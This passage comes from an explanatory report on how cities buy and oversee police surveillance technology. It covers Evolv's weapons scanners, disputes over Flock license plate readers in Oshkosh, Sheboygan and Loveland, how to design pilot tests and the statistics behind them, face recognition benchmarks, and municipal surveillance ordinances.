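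Some schools could also cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. The offer covered schools and districts that had signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023. It excluded those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The likely reason is that these customers had more opportunity to learn how the product performed. The offer did not extend to cities, hospitals or stadiums, regardless of what Evolv had told them.

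Even this limited remedy was controversial within the FTC. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the agency had no power to add a cancellation right to contracts that lacked one.

Evolv paid no penalty and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It said it disagreed with them and that the case concerned "past marketing language", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). The company estimated that the cancellation offer covered 237 scanners, about 4 percent of those in use. It also said the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". The order lets Evolv keep selling Express, but the FTC had alleged that the scanner missed weapons in schools, which is a criticism of the product as well as the advertising.

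### Sales and performance since the order

Many customers stayed with Evolv after the FTC's action. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports high satisfaction among schools and large venues. It also quotes the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt, who considers the technology's gains real but sees "a big gap between the promises and the reality".

The number of Evolv scanners in use grew by about 30 percent in the year to autumn 2025, and the company reported that they had intercepted guns at schools (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv Reports Rapid Growth Across Education, Stadium Security*, 2025). Evolv gained another 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $47.3 million, up 10 percent from a year earlier, and a stadium complex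 near Los Angeles renewed its subscription in November (Evolv, *Press Contacts*). Renewals suggest that customers find the scanners useful, perhaps because queues move faster or visitors feel safer, but they don't show how many weapons the scanners miss.

School records show that staff may have to handle many false alarms for each weapon found. NBC Chicago reported that Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, and that the scanners detected five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* cites an NBC Chicago investigation that found more than 85,000 false alarms on laptops between August 2023 and April 2024. If the knife and false alarm counts are both for Rockford, staff dealt with about 17,000 laptop alarms for every knife.

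A correct alert also doesn't help if staff don't act on it. After security at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in Australia missed guns in 2025, the head of the football league, Andrew Dillon, said staff had not done follow-up searches after alerts (Ground News' *'This was always bound to happen'*). Frequent false alarms could also lead to missed weapons, because guards who have checked hundreds of harmless bags may become less careful with the next one.

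In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle investors' claims that it had misled them about its main product, its testing and its accounting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). Two months later its X-ray bag scanner, eXpedite, joined Evolv Express on the federal government's list of qualified anti-terrorism technologies, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). That status limits a vendor's liability after a terrorist attack, but it doesn't indicate the false alarm rate a city should expect at its own entrances.

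## Capabilities that councils were not told about

Evolv's scanners caught fewer weapons than some buyers expected. Surveillance software can also do more than a council was told, which is harder to notice because an extra function doesn't cause missed weapons or false alarms.

The best-documented cases all concern Flock, and critics often call them lies. A wrong statement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was wrong; otherwise it is an error. If a company never mentions something the city would have wanted to know, that is an omission. The difference matters to a city deciding what to do next, because better-informed company representatives would make fewer errors but wouldn't prevent an omission if no one thought to ask.

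### A wrong answer in Oshkosh

Oshkosh, Wisconsin, has used Flock's license plate readers since 2022, and its council approved agreements that year and in 2025 with little opposition. By spring 2026, renewing the contract for the city's 25 cameras had become contentious. On March 31, the council discussed it for about three hours and voted 4–3 to postpone a decision. On April 21, it voted 6–1 to cut the proposed term from two years to one, then approved the contract 5–2, according to NBC 26's *Oshkosh Common Council approves one year contract to use Flock cameras*.

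Before the vote, council member Brad Spanbauer asked a Flock representative whether the system combined images to make a heat map of the movements of "a specific searched vehicle". Duke FM (2026) reports that the representative replied, "No, that is not available." The ACLU of Maine identifies the representative as Flock's chief information security officer and accuses the company of regularly misleading its customers.

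The next morning, police staff told their chief, Dean Smith, that the system did make heat maps, and he checked on screen himself. That evening he told a special meeting of the council that he could no longer recommend Flock. About an hour into the meeting, members voted 7–0 to rescind their approval. Deputy Mayor Karl Buelow said he was "deeply embarrassed" by his recommendation the night before. Mayor Matt Mugerauer and council member Paul Esslinger also voted to rescind, but said their earlier votes were reasonable given what they had been told.

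Flock's Josh Thomas confirmed to NBC 26 that the software has a mapping tool. It shows when a plate passed particular cameras during the 30 days that the system keeps the data. If a commuter passes two cameras on the way to work and the same two on the way home, 22 days a month, the system will hold 88 sightings of the car, and a map can show the pattern at a glance.

Flock treated the dispute as a misunderstanding. Before the council rescinded the contract, the company complained that activists had "misinterpreted and weaponized" its statements and asked for a chance to clarify them. According to the ACLU of Maine, Flock later called the matter "one small misconception" and "a minor nuance". This defence has some merit, because "heat map" can suggest a continuous record of a car's route, which plate readers don't keep, and the map adds no new data to the list of sightings. Will Freeman,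 the founder of DeFlock, told Boulder Reporting Lab that a driver had given him the Flock records for the driver's own car. Freeman said he had worked out within minutes where the driver lived and worked and when the driver usually came home.

But Spanbauer's question was hard to misunderstand. He asked about combining images of one searched vehicle, which is close to how Thomas later described the tool. The answer was therefore false, though the evidence doesn't show that the representative knew it. Smith declined to say whether the falsehood was deliberate. An error is plausible, because someone responsible for a system's security may rarely use its search screen. A lie would also have been easy to expose, since any officer with a login could disprove it, and the department had done so by the next morning.

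This also means Oshkosh's police had access to the right answer throughout the meeting. Smith had recommended the system without knowing about one of its functions, and nobody corrected the representative before the vote. If an officer had searched for a city-owned car in front of the council, members could have seen the map.

Smith still supports plate readers. After the vote, he said, "It's going to take longer for us to solve crime," according to NBC 26 reporter Goska. Flock said its system had played a key role that week in the capture of Wisconsin's most wanted murder suspect. In June, the city set up a commission of police officials, technology staff, a cybersecurity expert and residents to advise on other vendors, according to Duke FM. Another vendor's software may also map a car's sightings, so the council will still have to decide whether it objects to the mapping itself.

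### Traffic data from Sheboygan's cameras

In December 2023 the police chief of Sheboygan, Wisconsin, asked a council committee to support a contract for 15 Flock cameras, which the department would pay for with a grant. His report, in the City of Sheboygan's *Licensing, Hearings, and Public Safety Committee Agenda* (2023), described the product in two sentences and said officers would use the software to search for investigative leads. The attached contract limited the service to fighting crime and gathering evidence, and none of the 12 software features it listed measured traffic speed.

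In 2026 a Flock sales representative emailed Sheboygan's engineers and offered to sell them five years of data on traffic speeds and movements. The representative wrote that the city's cameras were already capturing the data, so no new hardware or software would be needed. Mayor Ryan Sorenson said the city had not known that its cameras were collecting this data, according to FOX6 News' *Sheboygan canceling Flock contract over undisclosed data tracking* (2026). He said the email came earlier in the summer, but FOX6 News' *Flock out, Axon in* dates it to March. Police say they learned of it in July. If the email did arrive in March, it may have taken months to get from the engineers to the police, who ran the cameras.

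Flock says the email concerned Traffic Analytics, a separate product it released in 2025. Flock Safety's *What Is Traffic Analytics* (2026) describes how the product turns plate-reader records into statistics on the number, type and speed of vehicles. It groups speeds into 15-minute intervals and stores no plates. Flock deletes the original records on the customer's usual schedule but may keep the statistics for five years. The company says nobody can use them to find a particular car or issue a speeding ticket. Road engineers need such statistics, which reveal far less about a driver than the plate records the city had knowingly bought.

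The offer of five years of data is puzzling because Sheboygan's cameras had been running only since early 2024. The representative may have meant how long Flock keeps the totals. But Sheboygan's contract set a 30-day limit on plate records. If the offer included any traffic from before the previous month, Flock must have calculated and saved those totals earlier, even though the city had not bought the product.

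Flock also says that it does not sell the data, and that the agency that owns the plate records owns the totals too. Both statements can be true if a customer pays for the software that displays the figures, but the distinction may not matter much to a mayor whose city has been asked to pay for information from its own cameras.

Flock apparently began compiling a new kind of information from Sheboygan's cameras without making sure that the city knew. Kenosha's police chief, Patrick Patton, said that he and other chiefs had not known about it either. However, no record has emerged of Flock telling Sheboygan that the cameras did not measure speed, and Flock's own salesperson revealed the product. The company could hardly have demonstrated it in 2023, two years before releasing it. Sheboygan's police believe that Flock also breached its contract, but this is less clear because one clause allowed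 the company to use anonymised data for its other products.

Sheboygan might have welcomed traffic counts if Flock had asked first. City staff began covering all 15 cameras in late August, according to TMJ4's *Sheboygan could cancel Flock Safety contract after police raise concerns* (2026). The current police chief, Kurt Zempel, credited the technology with helping to remove violent offenders and recover stolen vehicles, but said the city had to end the relationship. The mayor did not think residents needed to worry that their data had been shared improperly. FOX6 News' *Sheboygan Common Council votes to end Flock camera contract* reports that the council voted unanimously on September 8 to end the contract.

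### Federal access in Loveland

In Loveland, Colorado, the undisclosed capability was federal agencies' access to the city's license plate data. Tim Doran, the police chief, had raised concerns about federal agents using the data. According to the ACLU of Maine, Flock told him that federal agencies no longer had access to Loveland's cameras, and Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the press that the company had no federal contracts.

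Boulder Reporting Lab explains that federal agents had obtained access in two ways. Loveland's police had let the federal firearms agency, the ATF, use the department's Flock account for searches related to immigration enforcement. Flock had also given the US Border Patrol an account that let its agents request access from local departments.

In August 2025, the television station 9NEWS obtained records of Loveland police sharing license plate reader data with the Border Patrol. Flock then described this as "a 1-to-1 sharing relationship with Loveland". The company said that the Border Patrol was not a customer and that immigration agencies had no direct access to its network, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*. These statements made the sharing sound local. Flock later acknowledged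 a pilot with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that records from three police departments showed CBP had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. One department said it had not known or understood that it was sharing data with CBP.

On August 25, Langley (2025) conceded in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". He described limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users, so local departments could not easily tell them apart from other police. Langley said the company had paused all its federal pilots and would label federal users clearly and exclude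 them from statewide and national searches. According to Denver7's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies among investigation concerns*, the company was not aware of any immigration-related searches by the two agencies.

The federal trials had started long before the dispute in Loveland. Flock Safety's *Does Flock share data with ICE* lists seven.

| Federal agency | Pilot began | Pilot ended |
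|---|---|---|
| FBI | July 2021 | July 2023 |
| National Park Service, Tennessee | September 2021 | December 2024 |
| ATF, Louisville | August 2022 | May 2025 |
| ATF, Nashville | February 2023 | June 2025 |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service | January 2025 | April 2025 |
| HSI | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| CBP | May 2025 | August 2025 |

At least one federal agency was testing Flock's product at all times between July 2021 and August 2025. Flock says it offered these pilots to prospective customers before they signed a contract. A representative who told a council in those years that the company had no federal contracts might have been literally correct, but most council members would have understood this to mean that no federal agency was using the system.

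The claim that immigration agencies had no direct access can't be defended in the same way, because the CBP pilot was still running when Flock made the claim. It was false, and Langley's statement amounts to an admission of error. Someone at Flock must have known about the pilot to set up the agency's account, but there is no public evidence that the people who made the claim knew about it. Jonathan Paz, the former Flock representative, says he was misinformed in much the same way. Flock also failed to make sure local departments understood the pilots, which would have been an omission even if every public statement had been accurate.

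### How a system outgrows its approval

Flock can revise its software after a vote, so the list of features Sheboygan's council approved was out of date before the first contract term ended. Updates can also improve safeguards. By January 1, 2027, all of Flock's police customers will have to use a tool that flags abnormal searches and locks the officer out until the department has reviewed them, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026).

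Another update made outside scrutiny harder. Flock removed licence plates and officers' names from its network audit log, which records searches by other agencies. The company said people had been using published logs to identify undercover officers, and that nearly 200 law enforcement leaders had complained (FOX6 News, *Flock Safety responds as Wisconsin agencies drop camera contracts*, 2026). This risk is a serious reason to limit what the public can see. But *More Wisconsin communities are dropping Flock* (Holmes, 2026) points out that journalists and residents had used the same details to uncover misconduct. A council that approved the cameras after seeing the fuller log may now have a weaker safeguard.

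As in Richmond, sharing settings in Boulder, Colorado, made the city's camera data more widely available than the council realised. Boulder police left Flock's national lookup on for more than three years. On January 1, 2025 alone, searches by agencies around the country included Boulder's system 5,438 times. The following month, police chief Stephen Redfearn told council members that city policy prohibited using Boulder's data for immigration enforcement. He described the policy accurately, but the department later admitted to Boulder Reporting Lab that it could not speak for how other agencies used Flock. The Border Patrol had made more than 100 searches that included Boulder before the city left the national network in June 2025.

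Leaving the national network doesn't end all indirect access to a city's cameras. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Denver left in April 2025 but kept sharing data with other Colorado departments, including Loveland's. Anyone using Loveland's account could therefore still search Denver's cameras. Denver cut off Loveland's access after the federal sharing became public. A council that asks only which agencies its police share with won't learn who else those agencies have given access to.

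Many officials discovered only later that they had been sharing their Flock data more widely than they thought. Flock's usual answer is that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom information is shared", as it told NPR for Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Flock also says that ICE has no "direct access", but this answers a narrower question than most councils are asking, because a local officer can run a search for a federal agent whatever the settings for federal accounts. According to the ACLU, the Warren County Sheriff's Office ran more immigration-related searches than any other agency in Virginia and confirmed that federal agents had requested them.

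Sometimes the vendor discloses a capability and the city doesn't pass it on. Kenosha, Wisconsin, signed a long-term contract with Axon in January 2026 and is replacing its 31 Flock cameras with Axon's Outpost, which combines plate reading with live video. Axon's chief executive had presented both functions at a company event in 2025. Yet eight months after the city signed, no one in its government had mentioned Outpost in a public meeting, according to FOX6 News. The city announced the new cameras the day after the station reported on them. Patton, the police chief, had lost trust in Flock partly because it had not told him what its cameras were collecting. He defended the switch to Axon by pointing out that Axon turns off sharing between agencies by default.

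## Turning a demonstration into a test

A single search can show whether a function exists, as with Flock's maps in Oshkosh. To learn how often a product works, a city needs many attempts that the vendor did not choose, which takes more planning than technical skill.

### From a sales claim to a pass mark

Suppose a salesperson says a plate reader "catches every wanted car". Nobody can test that claim, because it doesn't specify the roads, the weather or how soon the police must hear about the car. The city could rewrite it as "On these four roads, by day and by night, officers will receive a correct alert within one minute for at least 95 percent of passing cars on the hot list." If the vendor considers 95 percent unrealistic on an unlit road, the city has learned about a weakness before the test.

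City staff should then choose the cases. They could put the plates of a dozen city-owned cars on a test hot list and drive the cars past the cameras, some with plates that are dirty or partly blocked by a bicycle rack. They should choose at random which car passes which camera and when, since even staff with no stake in the sale tend to pick convenient hours. Cars that are not on the list should also pass the cameras, to check for false alerts.

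The test should use the cameras, network and staff the city will rely on later. In Orlando, Amazon's engineers briefly got face recognition running, but the city couldn't keep it running on its own cameras. The vendor can train the dispatchers beforehand and then leave the room.

Before the test starts, the city and the vendor should record the software version and every setting, and nobody should change them until the test ends. Otherwise, the vendor of a weapons scanner could measure gun detection at a high sensitivity and false alarms at a low one, giving the city two good results that the scanner can't achieve together at any single setting.

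The operator should not know the schedule of test events, because a dispatcher who expects a blue van at 2:15 is more likely to spot it in a blurred picture. One employee can keep the schedule private and compare it with the alerts afterwards.

The test counts every attempt, including those that fail because of ordinary technical problems. If a camera is offline when a listed car passes, that is a miss, because the police would have missed a real suspect too. Suppose listed cars make 105 passes, five go undetected, and the vendor persuades the city to discard those five as technical problems. The city would then report 100 detections out of 100 passes instead of 100 out of 105.

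The city also has to set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if a product they like scores 91 percent, officials can easily persuade themselves that 90 was always enough.

### What a perfect score proves

If a product fails at a rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

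p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row applies to the salesperson's ten successful trips through the weapons scanner. For about 30 or more runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit as the table. Failures raise the limit. In the example of the 105 passes, counting the five misses puts it at almost 10 percent, and discarding them would lower it to 3 percent.

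Demanding a perfect score can be unfair to vendors. A city that wants to be confident of a miss rate below 5 percent could require 59 successes in a row, but a good product that misses 2 percent of cars would pass only 30 percent of the time. Allowing up to four misses in 181 runs gives the city the same protection against a bad product, and the good one would pass about 70 percent of the time.

The formula isn't reliable if the vendor picked the runs. A plate reader that misses 1 percent of cars by day and 20 percent at night has a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect score on 100 daytime passes. From that score, the formula would suggest a miss rate below 3 percent, but if a third of the city's traffic passes at night, the real rate is about 7 percent.

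### Utah's principles for buyers

The commission that reviewed Banjo also wrote 12 principles for public bodies that buy software. The Utah Office of the State Auditor issued them as recommendations on February 1, 2021. They are intended mainly for new technology and for companies without a long record.

The third principle is that a vendor should "clearly demonstrate the validity of their marketing claims". The commission advised particular caution when vendors claim to use artificial intelligence, combine many data sources, or analyze data in real time, all of which Banjo had claimed. A companion list of questions prompts officials to decide how they will check such claims during the competition and after the purchase.

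The fourth principle is that agencies should buy products whose value they can keep measuring, and should not accept anecdotes as proof. Vendors should propose success criteria that are easy to compare over time and with other vendors' results, and the project should report these figures automatically. The companion questions also cover which figures the agency will collect itself and how it will decide that the product is not performing. Answering the last question before buying gives the agency a standard for judging the product.

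The principles don't specify how many trials to run, what error rate to accept or who should run the test, so an agency could accept another rehearsed presentation as a demonstration of validity. The state auditor, John Dougall, said that the commission's expertise "would not be easy to re-create for every potential contract", according to KSL's *Utah audit of Banjo deal highlights concerns with AI, government contracts*. Publishing good questions shares some of that expertise with agencies, but they still need someone who can judge the answers.

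### San José's review and the vendor fact sheet

San José, California, has a more detailed process. Its *AI Handbook* (last updated March 2024) describes a seven-step review: a department's proposal, risk analysis, assessment, public engagement, a final decision, launch preparations and yearly monitoring. License plate readers and face recognition require a review, apparently regardless of price, because the handbook lists them separately from purchases large enough to require competitive procurement. A vendor's update can also trigger a new review, which could help a city in Sheboygan's position if it learns of the update.

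The department that wants the product has to state how the city can test it before use. That is the right thing to ask, but the handbook doesn't require a test. Its sample scoring system for competitions gives points for written answers, so a well-written proposal could still beat a better product, as may have happened in Utah.

A city's reviewers can stop a trial before it starts. According to the City of San José's *Privacy in Practice*, a vendor offered the city a pilot of ten light poles fitted with cameras and sensors, with plans to expand citywide. The reviewers rejected it because it was poorly set up and its security was questionable.

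Once a system is running, the department writes a one- or two-page annual report on measures such as accuracy, effectiveness and cost. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, in effect since June 28, 2024, requires the city to stop using a system that no longer provides "a positive outcome", unless the chief information officer grants an exception. Staff who like a system can probably always find a positive outcome, so the rule would be stronger if the city set a numerical threshold in advance.

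San José also started the GovAI Coalition after vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) presents its approach as a template that other agencies can adapt.

The GovAI Coalition's best-known tool is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form that vendors fill out. Vendors describe the data and conditions in which they tested the product, its current performance, and the conditions in which it performs poorly. They also list its configuration options and default settings, and say whether customers can keep the current model when a new one is released. Full answers would give a city most of what it needs to design a test.

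Few vendors give full answers. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed fact sheets and interviews with 19 vendors and public employees. In 21 of the sheets, the vendor reported no performance results, although 18 of those 21 vendors named a measure. Others gave a figure nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset. The coalition's review mainly checks fact sheets for completeness rather than accuracy. The sheets covered many kinds of municipal AI, from chatbots to permit reviews, so vendors of police technology may do better or worse.

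Vendors have some reason to be cautious. One told the researchers that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that competitors can use public-records law to read whatever a vendor gives a government. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. But neither problem prevents a vendor from measuring how often its own product is wrong.

Even a weak answer can be useful if the city follows it up. One vendor wrote that results "totally depend on the use case", and a city could have responded by naming its own use and proposing a trial. Frank answers are more useful. After a drone vendor described its product's limitations to one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, the city changed its policy to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the fact sheet as the start of a conversation,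 and they expect that cities will also need audits, pilots and tests.

### What federal face recognition benchmarks measure

Unlike most surveillance products, face recognition has a long-running independent test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, gives companies' algorithms the same images to search and publishes the error rates. Vendors like to cite high rankings. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA reported first place in every mugshot search, including one against 12 million identities, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

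Such a result is good evidence for a detective comparing a clear photograph with a gallery of booking pictures, but much weaker evidence about a street camera. An older edition of the test, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, used a main dataset of 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits, but only 90,000 faces from surveillance-style video. The algorithms in a later edition were, as NIST explains, prototypes from company laboratories, so a city may have bought a different version from the one that earned the ranking.

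NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* used video of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, in settings that included a sports arena and a passenger loading area. This is closer to street surveillance, but it doesn't show whether a city's own cameras are too high, its streets too dark or its network too slow. NIST's tests don't cover Orlando's main problems at all, because the agency starts with pictures it already has.

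The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a complete system on real streets. It had 400 volunteers walk past police cameras about ten times each, at four sites in London and one in Cardiff. An estimated 130,000 other people were in the crowds, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. The researchers knew which volunteers were on the watchlist, so they could count misses as well as false matches. The roughly 4,000 passes are less informative than passes by 4,000 different people would have been, because the software may miss the same face all ten times.

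The number of false matches depended heavily on the size of the watchlist. Computer Weekly reports that, at the recommended setting, the software wrongly matched one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, but only one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. On a street with 30,000 passers-by a day, the longer list would produce five false matches a day and the shorter list one every two days. A city therefore needs to know how many faces its police will put on the watchlist before it can apply anyone's test result.

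At that setting the test produced only seven false matches, all of people from ethnic minorities. Seven is too few to measure bias reliably, so the academic was right to object when police cited the study as evidence that the system was free of bias.

A test of one product can also mislead the buyer of another. Police in Essex, England, said they would use a match threshold of at least 0.6. Campaigners pointed out that this number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, while Essex used Corsight's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in the two products. Corsight's software correctly identified 89 percent of the people it should have recognised when the laboratory tested it. A separate Cambridge study found a statistically significant difference between demographic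 groups in how often the software recognised people, but the laboratory did not, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). A council that had read only one of the two studies could have been too sure about whether the software worked equally well for all groups.

### A model pilot for a plate reader

Most buyers of plate readers have no benchmark of this kind, so they need a pilot to get the evidence. The plan below is for a city that wants to test 20 fixed cameras against car theft. The council would approve and publish it before the vendor installs anything.

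| Part of the pilot | Rule |
|---|---|
| Comparison area | Staff form four pairs of similar neighbourhoods, and a coin toss decides which one in each pair gets five cameras |
| Duration | 12 months, compared with the 12 months before |
| Reading test | City cars make 181 passes by day and 181 after dark, with at most four misses in each set |
| Error log | Dispatchers record every alert as correct, misread or based on an outdated hot list |
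| Value to police | Detectives write down the leads they already have before they search the plate data |
| Cost | The department records the hours that officers spend on alerts and searches |
| Stopping rule | Alerts pause after any stop of the wrong driver, and the cameras go off if an outside agency gets unauthorised access |
| Public report | The city auditor publishes all results 60 days before any vote on renewal |

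The coin toss prevents the police from putting every camera where they expect the best results, or where thefts have just peaked and would probably fall anyway. It can't remove chance. Suppose each group of four neighbourhoods has about 500 car thefts a year. The comparison then uses four counts of about 500, one for each group before and after, and its margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500 + 1/500 + 1/500) = 0.18, or 18 percent

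The best study of plate readers found that they reduced vehicle thefts by about 11 percent. This pilot would probably miss an effect of that size, because it would need well over 2,000 thefts a year in each group to detect one reliably. Most cities should therefore publish the theft figures but base the decision on what a pilot can measure well, such as missed plates, wrong alerts and cases where a camera supplied the first useful lead.

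The detectives' notes matter most for that last measure. If a detective has already written "suspect's name and address known", nobody can later credit the camera with identifying the suspect. The auditor should check the notes against a random sample of the files. The notes also help with a weakness of the comparison. A car stolen in a neighbourhood without cameras may be driven past a camera elsewhere, and the case file would show any benefit from this that the theft figures miss.

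Supporters should not be able to end the pilot early because of a good month. If the city checked the theft figures every month and stopped at the first statistically significant result, its chance of finding an effect where none exists would rise from 5 percent to about 20 percent. But the city should be able to act on a dangerous mistake without waiting a year.

The vendor should see the draft report and be able to publish a reply, but it should not edit the text, as Evolv edited the report on the test of its scanner. Sixty days gives residents and council members time to read the report and ask for missing figures.

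The test needs a few changes for a gunshot sensor. Officers would fire live rounds into a bullet trap at randomly chosen places and times, without telling the company's reviewers. Police would also fill in the same form after every alert and every 911 call about gunfire so that evaluators could compare the two, which wasn't possible in Fayetteville.

### Who can afford to test

At $3,000 each, the 20 cameras would cost $60,000 for the year. If the test drives, logs and file checks took 16 hours a month and the report another 120 hours, the evaluation would take about 310 hours and cost nearly $19,000 at $60 an hour. That is a reasonable price for a city considering a long contract. Melrose pays $3,000 a year for three cameras, so the same evaluation would cost it about six times what it pays for the cameras each year.

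Small cities also lack people to do the work, and even states have this problem. Many states have created senior AI posts without enough staff, money or authority, according to a survey by the association of state chief information officers described in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Some of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had asked university researchers to help evaluate a pilot. These researchers can provide the statistical skill that a police department lacks.

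Vendors that withhold performance data, or refuse access before a contract is signed, may also resist independent testing. They can fairly object to revealing how a product works, but a test doesn't require that. Companies send NIST their algorithms as compiled software, which the agency can run without seeing how the algorithms work. A city that tests a camera by driving its own cars past it learns even less about the vendor's methods. A vendor that still refuses is keeping its error rate secret, and the city should treat the refusal as a reason not to buy.

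Shared testing could solve much of the cost problem. The National Physical Laboratory has reused the images from its study for the Metropolitan Police to test other companies' software, including the product described in its *Cognitec NPL Equitability Report* (2025). Collecting the images was a large job, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each test, and buyers can compare the results because every product is tested on the same faces. American cities could do the same with recordings of license plates at night or of gunfire and fireworks.

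Cities already have an organisation that could arrange the tests, the GovAI Coalition. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies, which had submitted over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. Members could attach test results to those contracts, so a town joining one would get evidence as well as a price. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the coalition help governments share their buying experience, and advise it not to base a quality certificate solely on what vendors write about themselves. Member agencies should pay for the tests, because a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to please them.

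A shared result would apply only to the version tested, and it might not hold for the town's own roads and weather. The town could check this cheaply. Two employees with a few borrowed cars could make 59 passes on a random schedule over several days and nights. If the cameras missed many of the cars, the town would know that the shared result did not apply there.

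## Surveillance ordinances, advisory boards and renewal votes

Most American cities can buy a surveillance product without testing it or describing it in public. Around two dozen cities and counties have a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires public review and council approval before the police acquire or use such a product. The ACLU has promoted a model text since 2016, the year Santa Clara County, California, adopted the first of these laws. The model text requires the police to make their case in writing before the vote, but it doesn't require a test that would reveal a product's error rate.

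### How an ordinance works

Oakland's 2018 surveillance ordinance applies to products based on what they do, whereas ordinary purchasing rules depend mainly on price. It covers devices and software that collect or process information someone could link to a person or group, with exceptions for things like office computers. The police need the council's approval before they accept a grant or donation for such technology, acquire it free of charge, or use it in a way the council hasn't already approved. The ordinance therefore covers free pilots and private gifts, which avoid a vote in many other cities. A software update that gives cameras a new purpose should also need approval, but the city can only enforce this if someone there notices the change.

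The department first writes an impact report, which describes the product, its cost and its likely effect on civil liberties, and a use policy, which sets the rules for officers. In its *Automated License Plate Reader Surveillance Impact Report* (2023), the Oakland Police Department disclosed that Flock's software could search for a car by its roof rack, logos or spare tyre. It acknowledged that this "may implicate additional privacy concerns" and argued that it could check officers' searches with audit tools, which were also part of Flock's software. Oakland's council could read about this sensitive function before voting, while Oshkosh's council learned of one the day after its vote.

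An advisory board then reviews both documents in public and makes a recommendation, and the council holds a hearing. To approve the technology, Oakland's council must find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The ordinance has no formula for weighing solved burglaries against lost privacy and sets no standard of evidence, so the council can find that the benefits outweigh the costs based on an arrest count with nothing to compare it to.

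After approval, the department reports every year on how it used the technology and on the results. The advisory board can find that the technology's benefits still outweigh its costs, recommend that the city stop using it, or propose changes to the policy, according to Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026). Residents can sue the city if it breaks the ordinance.

### How the laws differ

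| City and year | Review before use | Who approves | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2017 | Impact report and public comment | Council | Added a community working group in 2018 |
| Oakland, 2018 | Privacy Advisory Commission | Council | Banned face recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in 2021 |
| New York, 2020 | Police publish a draft policy for comment 90 days ahead | Police | Required a separate policy for each technology in 2025 |
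| San Diego, 2022 | Privacy Advisory Board | Council | Extended the deadline for reviewing existing tools, then narrowed the law's scope in 2024 |

New York's law, the POST Act, gives the city council no vote on police surveillance technology. The law can still inform the public, but only if the police write useful policies. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police found that the department had covered several technologies with one general policy, which made it hard to tell what each could do. A 2025 amendment was meant to stop this.

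San Diego loosened its law largely because it applied to tools the city already owned as well as new ones, which left departments with hundreds to review. San Francisco's voters went further in March 2024, when they approved a measure that lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. The city's supervisors will then vote on a tool that officers already use, as they would after a free pilot.

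### Oakland's 7–1 vote

In autumn 2025, Oakland's police asked for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock. The contract would keep the city's 290 plate readers, add 40 cameras that can pan and zoom, and connect private cameras to the police network. The Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October. On November 18, the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2, according to Piedmont Exedra.

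An amended version would normally have gone back to that committee, but the Rules Committee sent the contract straight to the full council. KQED's *Oakland's License Plate Camera Contract Is Back Up for a Vote* quotes a campaigner who said the public had less than 24 hours' notice of the committee's decision. Council member Carroll Fife objected that the process lacked "transparency and democracy". An ordinance can guarantee that a commission gives its opinion, but a council can still use a faster procedure to get past a deadlock.

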